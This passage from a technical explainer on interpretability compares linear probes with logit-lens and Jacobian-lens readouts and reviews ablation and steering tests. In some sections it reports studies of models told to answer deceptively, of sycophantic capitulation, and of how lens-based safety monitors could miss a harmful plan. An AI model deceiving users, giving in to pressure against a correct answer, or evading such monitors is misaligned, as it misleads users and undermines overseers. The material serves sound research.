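An informal attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 ran into both problems. A self-described beginner wrote the code with help from AI and tested how highly the lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In the smaller model (124 million parameters), the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. In GPT-2 medium (355 million), it did about as well as the logit lens at one of 23 layers and worse at the rest. Computing the lens from 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

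The fixed contribution had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Without that contribution, the Jacobian lens's typical rank for the right token at the first layer worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so random guessing would give a rank of about 25,000. The lens's apparently better-than-random score had come from favouring common tokens. The logit lens's rank also worsened, from 43 to 910, but was still far better than the Jacobian lens's.

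Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's matrix raised its score enough to beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers, but it scored well because it predicted filler tokens, which are often a good guess. Across the 60 prompts, its top predictions included only nine different tokens, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces.

The experiment is weak evidence about whether the Jacobian lens can find unspoken words, because it mainly tested next-token prediction, where the Jacobian lens had also trailed the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is stronger evidence against it because it includes effects on later positions. The settings may partly explain the poor results, since leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved its average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. That was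 still much worse than the logit lens, which works unusually well on GPT-2. These results are a reason to test the Jacobian lens on a small model before relying on it there.

Two quick checks can catch these problems. One is to count how many different tokens rank first across unrelated prompts. If the number is very small, the readout hardly depends on the input. The other is to subtract each token's average score over many prompts and rank the tokens again. Tokens that stay near the top score high because of something in the particular prompt.

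### What a blank readout supports

If a word is missing from a readout, a researcher can directly conclude only that the chosen map doesn't give the word's token a high score at that layer and position. To conclude anything about what the model has worked out, the researcher needs to know how often the readout includes such words when the model does represent them.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model has or hasn't worked out a particular word. On similar prompts with known answers, the lens shows the word in 80% of the cases where the model has worked it out and in 5% of the others. If the word is missing from the readout, the probability that the model has worked it out falls from 50% to 17%. If the lens shows only 20% of the words the model has worked out, perhaps because they are several tokens long, the probability falls only to 46%.

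The test prompts have to resemble the case in question. A lens that reliably finds "spider" in a question about legs may not find "past" in a story the model is continuing, and a high detection rate at a late layer doesn't imply a high rate at an early one.

This matters most for safety monitoring, where an empty readout might reassure people that a model has no harmful plan. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for flagging transcripts but don't claim it is sufficient. It might miss a plan because no single token names it. It might also miss a harmful behaviour that training has made routine, as it does with line-breaking.

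## Comparing the probe and the readout on the same examples

A researcher can run a probe and a direct readout on the same activations and check whether they give the same answers. The readout's direction does not depend on the researcher's labels, so if the two methods agree on held-out examples, it is hard to argue that the probe learned the task by itself.

Disagreement between the probe and the readout is harder to interpret, because a readout can fail even when the activation encodes the property. This can happen when the readout is taken from an earlier layer or when the property has no obvious word. The readout also involves some fitting, because someone has to choose the answer words and the layer. A researcher who tries 20 pairs of words at 30 layers and keeps the best result has chosen among 600 readouts.

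The model may also have learned the same confound as the probe. In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied a vision transformer's class matrix to the activations of single image patches. In one of their models, ViT-B/32, training had applied this matrix only to the CLS token, an extra position that gathers information for the answer. The right class still got the highest score for 61% of the patches in the last block. When Vilas and colleagues stopped the patches from exchanging information through attention, this share fell to 0.1%, so the readout depended on information the network had combined from several patches.

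However, 56% of the patches that didn't show the object also gave the right class, and 39% still did after Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input. A patch of grass might score highly for "zebra" because zebras often stand on grass. A probe trained on the same photographs could learn the same association, and the two methods would then agree even though neither had detected the animal.

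### Fitting one part at a time

A probe can be more accurate than a readout because it has a better cut-off, adjusts for a layer whose coordinates differ from the final layer's, or uses another direction altogether. Fitting these parts one at a time shows how much each contributes. In the table, h is the activation, u is the output row for answer A minus the row for answer B, and the accuracies are invented.

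| Method | Answers A if | What the researcher fits | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readout | `u · h > 0` | Nothing | 70% |
| Readout with a fitted threshold | `u · h > t` | One number, t | 86% |
| Readout after a fitted linear map | `u · (M h) > t` | t, and a matrix M fitted without the labels | 88% |
| Free probe | `w · h > t` | t and every entry of w | 90% |

The free probe scores 90% and the raw readout 70%, but changing only the readout's threshold closes 16 points of that gap. Most of the information that the raw readout seemed to lack was already in the model's margin between A and B, and those 16 points were lost because the cut-off was wrong. Reporting only the 70% and the 90% would make it seem that the model holds much more information than reaches its output.

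A poorly placed threshold can lower accuracy by 16 points. For example, suppose that A and B are equally often right, and that the margin is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, with a mean of 2.40 when A is right and 0.24 when B is right. The model answers A when the margin is above zero, which happens in 99% of the cases where A is right, but also in 59% of the cases where B is right. Its accuracy is 70%. Moving the threshold to 1.32, halfway between the means, raises the accuracy to 86%. The AUROC is 0.94 either way because it doesn't depend on the threshold, so comparing the AUROCs of the probe and the raw readout is a quick way to remove the threshold's effect.

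The researcher must not fit the matrix M to the labels, because the third method would then be the same as the free probe. Since `u · (M h) = (Mᵀu) · h`, a free choice of M can turn u into any direction w, for example with `M = u wᵀ / ‖u‖²`. The tuned lens and Jacobian lens matrices are both suitable, and no matrix is needed at the last layer.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, used another method that needs no labelled examples. They classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by comparing each description's activation with the activations for the names of the possible countries, such as "France". The directions therefore come from activations rather than the output matrix. Saurez and colleagues then trained a matrix, using only the names, to move the names' activations further apart.

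In Llama 3 8B, the matrix raised accuracy on six classes of animals from 84% to 94% but lowered it on countries from 83% to 80%. These figures are for the best attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), and picking the best of many heads inflates the scores. For example, GPT-2 small reached 25% on the animals without the matrix, but the best of its 144 heads would have scored about 22% if they had all guessed at random.

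All four methods should use the same training, validation and test examples. If the researcher picks the probe's best layer out of 32, they should also pick the readout's best layer from those 32. The free probe can reproduce any of the other methods, so if it scores lower than they do on the test set, it has probably overfitted.

Judging a small difference in accuracy requires a paired test, which compares the two methods' answers on each example. With 400 test examples, going from 88% to 90% is a net gain of eight correct answers. If the two methods disagree on 40 examples and the free probe is right on 24 of them, 40 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The threshold's 16-point difference amounts to 64 examples, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

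### What each combination of results leaves open

| Probe | Readout | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The activation holds the property and the model expresses it, or both methods follow the same confound |
| Succeeds | Fails | The threshold, coordinates or answer words don't suit the readout; later layers suppress the information or don't pass it on; the probe learned the task itself or follows a confound |
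| Fails | Succeeds | The probe had too little data or unsuitable data; the property isn't linear at the probed layer; the model gets the right answers by a shortcut |
| Fails | Fails | The network lacks the property, holds it elsewhere or in a nonlinear form, or represents it differently from the label |

Suppression can explain why a readout finds the answer in the middle of a network but not at the end. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page in Oliver's Notes, gives the example of attention heads that lower the score of a word already in the text. Such a word can have the highest score in the middle layers but not at the output.

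At the last layer of a language model, a well-trained probe should rarely do worse than the readout, because the readout is also linear. A probe may do worse if the network's output layer is nonlinear. Saurez and colleagues trained such a network, a two-layer transformer, on division modulo 97. It was right about 95% of the time on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded.

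### Finding the image patches that matter

Vilas and colleagues compared the class matrix with linear probes. They trained a separate probe for each position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten examples per class. In some inner layers, the probes were more accurate than the class matrix.

Vilas and colleagues then tested which method better identifies the patches that the model relies on. They ranked the patches by importance, removed them one at a time, and measured the model's accuracy after each removal. If a ranking is good, accuracy should stay high for longer when the least important patches go first, and fall quickly when the most important go first. With a ranking based on the class matrix, accuracy averaged 84% over the whole removal when the least important patches went first and 41% when the most important did. The model could lose up to 60% of the patches without becoming less accurate.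 The probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered. They conclude that a probe can pick up features that the model ignores when it classifies an image.

The two rankings, however, used different calculations as well as different directions. For the class matrix, Vilas and colleagues calculated how much better the CLS token would match the right class if it drew more on a given patch, which estimates the patch's influence on the answer. For the probes, they used only how highly the patch's own probe ranked the right class. That score describes how easily the class can be read from the patch. The class can be easy to read from a patch that passes nothing on to the CLS token, as happened in the final layers of the transformer that counts objects.

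A fairer test would rank the patches by their raw class-matrix scores, or calculate influence with the probes' directions as well. The experiment shows that a patch can be readable without being influential, but not that the class matrix finds influential patches better than a probe does. The probes' higher accuracy in inner layers isn't good evidence of unexpressed knowledge either, because Vilas and colleagues applied the class matrix to those layers without a fitted map.

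### Probes against direct questions

Some researchers have described a language model as lying when it gives a wrong answer and a probe finds the right one. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations for this mismatch in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They queried each model directly by comparing the probabilities it gave to two possible answers. They then trained a linear probe on last-layer activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also tried a weighted average of the query and probe outputs.

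| Dataset and model | Query | Probe | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions), GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions), GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims), GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The largest gaps are on CREAK, where the query compares the words "true" and "false". A model biased towards one of these words will choose it too often. Both models scored about 50% on CREAK and exactly 61.8% on BoolQ, which would happen if they gave nearly the same answer every time. The comparison doesn't include a readout with a fitted threshold, which would have tested this. On SciQ, the query compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so a preference for "true" or "false" can't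 explain the gap of 3 to 5 points.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The probes were well calibrated, while querying GPT-J gave reasonably calibrated probabilities on SciQ and poorly calibrated ones on the other two datasets. But better calibration can explain the accuracy gap only where it changes which answer is more probable. If a correction lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 95% to 60%, the model still gets the question wrong.

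Liu and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by confidence. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right, although they don't mean that the model intends to deceive. In "heterogeneity", the two methods do better on different questions. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had more of them, along with many cases where the probe, not the model, was wrong.

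The averages in the last column show that the probe also missed some useful information in the model's output. On SciQ, adding GPT-J's query to the probe raised accuracy by almost two points.

The probes also had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, which the queries didn't. Liu and colleagues gave the queries similar help by fine-tuning GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers. The fine-tuned model's queries beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the activations too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the readout, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from training on labels. The queries also used only one prompt template per experiment, and Liu and colleagues expect that better prompts would change the results, especially on CREAK.

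### Ranking the answers to one question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues removed the threshold from the comparison. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher:

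`K = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs`

Raising every score by the same amount leaves K unchanged, so a misplaced threshold can't lower it.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's scores. "True" is the probability that the model calls an answer true when asked to check it.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | "True" | Probe |
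|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would have rejected all six answers. Yet it ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

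The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. It beat the best output score, which was always "True", by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. In Llama, the other output scores were much further behind the probe, so asking the model to check an answer revealed much of what the other output scores had missed.

Ranking answers to one question is a stricter test than judging separate statements. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe can do well on separate statements by detecting how uncertain the model is, without any information about which answer is right.

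Part of the probe's lead in their study may come from its training. They define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every possible score based on the outputs, but they tested only three output scores and fitted none of them. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, so it could not have memorised the tested facts, but it could have learned to correct general biases, such as a preference for common names. A classifier trained on the output scores with the same labels would show how much of the lead comes from such corrections.

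On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The right answers in the probe's training data were mostly the model's own first choices and the wrong ones were random samples, so the probe could have learned to recognise answers that the model gives readily. But such a probe would put an answer that the model never gives near the bottom of its ranking, so this confound can't explain the 9%.

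Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy less than the gap in K suggests. The models' normal answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers gave 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score gave 23.7%. The probe's choices would have been right 32.0% of the time if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### A probe and a Yes/No answer from the same run

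Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, took a probe's prediction and the model's Yes/No answer from the same run on the same prompt. Their questions contradict common sense. In one, the model has to reason about a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, the probes were right at least 96.9% of the time in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The Yes/No answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time, and a logit lens on earlier layers reached at most 58%. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models often encode the right answer but fail to express it.

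"Yes" was the right answer to 47.5% of the questions. Ding and Zhang argue that the models' low accuracy therefore can't come from always answering "Yes", but several models did nearly that:

| Model | Share of "Yes" answers | Yes/No accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 49% |

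A model that always answers "Yes" can still rank the questions well, as Qwen3-0.6B did in Villuri and colleagues' test. Ding and Zhang fitted a threshold on another version of the questions, and a single threshold, at a margin of about −6.15, separated their calibration examples perfectly. This means the model's own margin already ranked them perfectly, so at least on those examples the problem was where the threshold was set. Ding and Zhang call the fit degenerate and don't count it as an improvement. This can't be confirmed on the test questions, because "Yes" was the right answer to all of them and a threshold that always gave "Yes" would have scored 100%.

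The probe's task may also have been easier than it looks. Half of its 160 training prompts contained a question about whether one thing causes another, and the other half contained the same question with cause and effect swapped. A probe can tell these apart by word order. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4, which seems early for a model to have worked through a causal story. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label partly coincides with the question's format. Their control task can't detect this because both versions of a question had the same random label.

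Ding and Zhang built a further set of prompts to distinguish a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. The gap disappeared on these prompts, with the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's Yes/No answers both right on all 24 prompts of each of six kinds. This doesn't refute the original claim, because the new prompts may not conflict with common sense. Leaving two of the six kinds out of the probe's training data cut its accuracy on one of them to 8%, while the model still answered every prompt of that kind correctly. Probes also transferred poorly between five wordings of the original questions, averaging 67% accuracy on wordings absent from their training data.

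The best evidence that the models had computed more than their Yes/No answers showed comes from changing the question format, which requires no probe. When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B "Did X cause Y?", it answered 26% of the questions correctly. When it had to choose between an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X, it was right 99% of the time. A simple preference for option A, which was always the right arrow, doesn't explain the result, because accuracy stayed below 40% when the options were "A. Yes" and "B. No".

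### Why the angle between two directions can mislead

Another way to compare a probe with a readout is to calculate the cosine between the probe's vector w and the output direction u. The cosine depends on the coordinates of the activations, which the model's outputs don't determine, so a value near 1 or 0 isn't enough to show whether the probe and the readout detect the same thing.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule. If A is an invertible matrix, one can multiply every output row by A and every activation that enters the output layer by the inverse of A's transpose. All the logits stay the same. Multiplying the probe's vector by A preserves its predictions as well. In this example, A triples the first entry of each vector:

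| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (x, y) | (x/3, y) |
| Output direction u | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Probe vector w | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Readout score | x + y | x + y |
| Probe score | x − y | x − y |
| Cosine between u and w | 0 | 0.8 |

The cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, although each method still gives the same answer as before on every example. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point about the claim that models represent concepts as directions. It treats this as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

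Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a replacement for the ordinary dot product, called the causal inner product. They chose it so that the directions of two concepts are perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical number can. Park and colleagues estimate it as

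`⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ w`

where C is the covariance matrix of the output rows over the vocabulary. Suppose that C is the identity matrix in the original coordinates above. The product of u and w is then 1 − 1 = 0. In the new coordinates, the variance of the first entry is nine times as large, and the product is 9/9 − 1/1, which is again 0. A cosine based on this product is therefore the same in both columns.

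The causal inner product also relates directions that measure a concept to directions that change it. The difference between the output rows for "queen" and "king" measures gender, as a probe would. To change the gender in the model's answer, a researcher has to add a vector to the activation, and the theory gives `C⁻¹u` as that vector. A plain cosine between a probe's weights and a steering vector does not account for this distinction, which resembles the one between a probe's weights and its activation pattern. Park and colleagues found evidence in LLaMA-2 that such directions exist and that the choice of inner product matters.

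A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the right angles Park and colleagues report between concepts appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Even random directions in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular, so a causal cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a probe and a readout detect different things.

Comparing the two methods' scores on held-out examples doesn't require choosing an inner product, because the correlation between `u · h` and `w · h` is the same in all coordinates. The researcher should calculate this correlation separately for each class, since the scores of any two accurate methods will correlate over the whole test set just by following the label. A high correlation within the classes means the two methods respond to much the same variation and tend to make the same mistakes. In the example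 above, if x and y vary independently and by equal amounts within each class, the correlation is 0, even in the coordinates where the cosine is 0.8.

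## Testing by intervention whether the model uses what was found

A probe can read a property that did not help a network with its training task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on ordinary sentence pairs and others on the same number of pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They repeated this with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular. They then trained probes (small networks with a hidden layer) on sentences in which the property varied.

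| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80% to 83% | 78% to 83% |
| Number of the subject | 77% to 82% | 76% to 80% |
| Number of the object | 73% to 76% | 72% to 75% |

The ranges cover four networks, and guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors, the probes identified tense correctly only 60% to 64% of the time, but their accuracy was still almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

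The rules that sorted the sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably stayed in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which networks learned to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller vectors retained less information about the "c".

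A readout that matches the expected answer doesn't prove that the model uses that information either. At a middle layer, the logit lens may rank "Paris" first, but later layers may overwrite that part of the activation or take the answer from another position. At the last layer, the model may have reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun. Showing what the model uses requires changing the activation.

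### Removing, adding and swapping

The formula for removing a probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length one, can include a strength α:

`h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ`

Setting α = 1 removes the entire projection onto ŵ. A value between 0 and 1 removes part of it, and a negative value enlarges it.

Suppose that the activation is (5, 5, 1) and a probe for plural subjects has the weights (3, 4, 0). The weights have length 5, so ŵ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The removal then takes three steps:

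1. Take the dot product of h and ŵ, which is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
2. Multiply ŵ by 7, which gives (4.2, 5.6, 0).
3. Subtract this from h, which gives (0.8, −0.6, 1).

The dot product of the new activation and ŵ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the new activation has no component along the probe's direction. If the output row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (1, 0, −1), the margin of "are" over "is" falls from 5 − 1 = 4 to 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the answer changes from "are" to "is".

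Setting the projection to 0 could still mislead. If plural subjects have an average projection of 7 and singular subjects an average of 5, it moves every activation far outside its usual range, which might change the answer by itself. The researcher could instead set the projection to the overall average of 6. The activation then becomes (4.4, 4.2, 1), the margin is 3.4, and the answer stays "are". Both versions erase the difference between singular and plural along ŵ, so a study should report which one it used.

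Steering instead adds a vector, multiplied by a strength α, to every activation. This tests whether more of the direction produces more of the behaviour, whereas removal tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, sets a strict standard for steering by comparing the steered model's actions with the model's actions on an input where the property really is different.

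A swap exchanges two concepts. Suppose a model is about to name soccer as its answer, and v_s and v_t are the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby". The researcher finds the amounts c_s and c_t that make `c_s v_s + c_t v_t` as close as possible to h, then exchanges them:

`h′ = h + (c_t − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_t)v_t`

If the amounts along the two directions were 3 and 0.5, swapping them makes them 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to those directions unchanged. Swapping tests a more specific prediction than removal does, because the model should now answer "Rugby", not just something other than "Soccer". The activation also still represents a sport, so it may stay closer to its usual range.

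### Random directions, other tasks and coherent output

Almost any large change to an activation can alter the output, so the researcher repeats the intervention with random directions. For steering, a random vector of the same length is a fair comparison. For removal, a random direction may take out much less of the activation than the probe's direction does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. If the probe's direction accounts for 5%, removing it takes out about 200 times as much. A stricter control removes an equal amount along random directions.

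In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of control when testing whether models trained on text and images use image-related directions even when they reason about text alone. They computed a direction by subtracting the average image representation from the average text representation. Removing it at one layer of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation puzzles described in words. Accuracy on true/false logic expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the removal had not simply damaged the model. None of 101 random directions matched the effect.

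For the stricter control, they removed directions throughout a block of eight layers and measured how much more accuracy the model lost on navigation than on logic. The difference was 15.2 points for their direction. For random directions that removed the same amount, it averaged −1.9 points, with a spread of 3.6.

In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, a probe could decode spatial information from the pathway that interprets images. Attempts to remove this information damaged performance broadly rather than selectively on spatial puzzles. The models may not use this information, or it may share directions with so much else that Zhang and colleagues could not remove it separately.

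The output also has to remain coherent. If an intervention makes the model produce gibberish, its answers change, but that isn't evidence that it was using the property. Checking only that each answer is still "True" or "False" can miss subtler damage. The software used to intervene can also disrupt the output. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of replies when run in their intervention program, even with no direction removed, compared with under 1% in their usual program. They therefore generated the replies with and without removal in the same program.

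The behaviour must also have room to change. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested a direction from which a probe could recover the truth perfectly. Adding it at four strengths, up to 8.6% of an activation's typical length, had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. But the model answered none of those questions truthfully without the intervention, so the test could only have detected an increase. Adding the same vector every time could also push some answers towards the truth and others away from it, so the study included a version that added or subtracted the vector depending on the correct answer, which requires knowing the answer in advance.

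### Removing all of a property and nothing else

The best-known removal test is amnesic probing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They removed a property such as part of speech from the activation, passed the result to the layer that predicts the word, and measured how the predictions changed. Removing one direction may not be enough, because a new probe can find the property along another. The procedure therefore trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until new probes can only guess.

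Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property didn't indicate how much BERT relied on that property to predict words. Some properties that probes could read well mattered little for the predictions.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probe-based methods for removing a concept can leave part of it in place and, in the worst case, destroy every feature the model needs for its task. This happens because a probe's weights don't match the concept exactly. Even in a setup designed to favour the concept's own features, the trained probe gave some weight to other features.

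The earlier example of a signal mixed with noise shows both errors. The activation is (s + n, n), where s is the property (+1 or −1) and n is the noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1).

| Direction removed | What remains |
|---|---|
| None | (s + n, n) |
| The probe's weights, (1, −1) | (n + s/2, n + s/2) |
| Then the second probe's weights, (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Instead, the signal's direction, (1, 0) | (0, n) |

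After the first removal, half of s remains in each number, so with noise of standard deviation 3, a new probe would still be right about 57% of the time. The second removal deletes the rest of s but also all of n, which the model might need for something else, so a fall in performance would not be evidence that the model had used s. Removing the signal's own direction deletes s in one step and leaves n intact.

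In this example, the difference of class means would have supplied that direction. With real activations, that difference can also include confounds. After every removal, a researcher should train a fresh probe to check whether the property is gone, and test whether probes can still decode unrelated properties. If the property remains, the model may still use it even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

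Later layers can also recompute the property from other information in the text. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore removed their direction at every layer, which prevents the model from writing to it again but disturbs more of the computation.

### Features chosen by geometry or by activity

Even when a model uses a probe's direction, the features most closely aligned with it may not be the ones that affect behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer deceptively when asked about factual statements. They used the truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

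They split the activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Here the set contained 16,384 directions, called features. If feature i is active with strength f_i and has direction d_i, the probe's score is approximately

`w · h ≈ sum of f_i (w · d_i)`

The geometric ranking uses only the size of w · d_i, which measures how well the feature lines up with the probe, and leaves out the feature's activity, f_i. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 5 adds 1.5.

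Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features by gradient, meaning how strongly a small change in the feature affects the margin between "True" and "False". In another method, they searched for a few features whose alignment and activity together reproduced the probe's score. They removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed.

| Removed | Answers changed | Relative change in probe score |
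|---|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features high in both alignment and gradient | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features with the best alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features chosen by geometry alone changed about a third as many answers as removing those chosen using activity as well. It changed fewer answers even though it removed more of the activation's length, 13.9% against 5.7% for the features high in both rankings. Every answer was still "True" or "False".

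Despite the paper's title, the first row shows that the probe's direction as a whole did affect the model's answers, so the experiment isn't an example of a decodable direction that the model ignores. It does show that the weights alone are a poor guide to which features produce the effect. Tiwari and colleagues tested mainly one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

It is harder to tell whether the model used these features as a representation of truth. In a run on 800 statements, removing the 16 features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so most changes would be expected to go that way. Its factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

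These totals imply that at least 70 of the 86 changes were to answers about true statements, even though true statements made up at most 45% of the model's original "True" answers. One possible explanation is that the features encode truth. Another is that a model trying to lie is less sure when it answers "True" to a true statement, so a general push towards "False" changes those answers first. Comparing statements with equal initial margins would help separate the two explanations.

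### Whether a better probe finds a more influential direction

Aamir and Bin Adil studied capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked general-knowledge questions and replied to right answers with objections such as "Are you certain about that?" They counted a change from a right answer to a wrong one as giving in. For questions that had produced both outcomes, they computed a direction by taking the average activation before the model gave in and subtracting the average before it held firm. They tested this direction on questions not used to compute it, and set a minimum AUROC of 0.70 before collecting any data.

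They then removed the direction in three models and asked a separate set of questions:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Flips before removal | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only removing the best direction had a detectable effect. It cut flips by about a quarter, and the model didn't refuse to commit to an answer more often. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted flips better than shuffled labels did, but removing it had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether the model uses its direction.

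Three results give such a rule little support. They come from three different models, so a difference between the models could explain them as well as a difference between the probes. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so its direction might matter just as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, though the interval for Llama excludes an effect of that size. The Qwen2.5-7B test also had no random direction of equal size as a control, only a comparison with weaker directions in other models. The rule predicts no effect in a fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that test because of its cost.

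A high score doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found, as the perfect probe in *The Truth Was Never Gone* illustrates. Removal and steering can also disagree. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), adding a direction related to failures on medical questions did not correct the model's errors, but erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.01). The probe's confidence on a question was unrelated to the effect of steering on that question (correlation −0.002).

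The paper's explanation is that about 88% of the difference between the two groups of activations was shared with other computation the task needs. Removing a shared direction can damage that computation, but adding more of the direction doesn't supply what the model lacked when it answered wrongly. Someone who tried only steering would have concluded that the direction didn't matter.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) found that probes could predict well above chance, from early in a chain of thought, whether the final answer would be right. It warns that the direction a probe finds may still not be the best one for steering, even if it plays a part in the model's reasoning. This may be partly because some of a probe's weights only cancel noise.

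### The part of a concept that reaches the output

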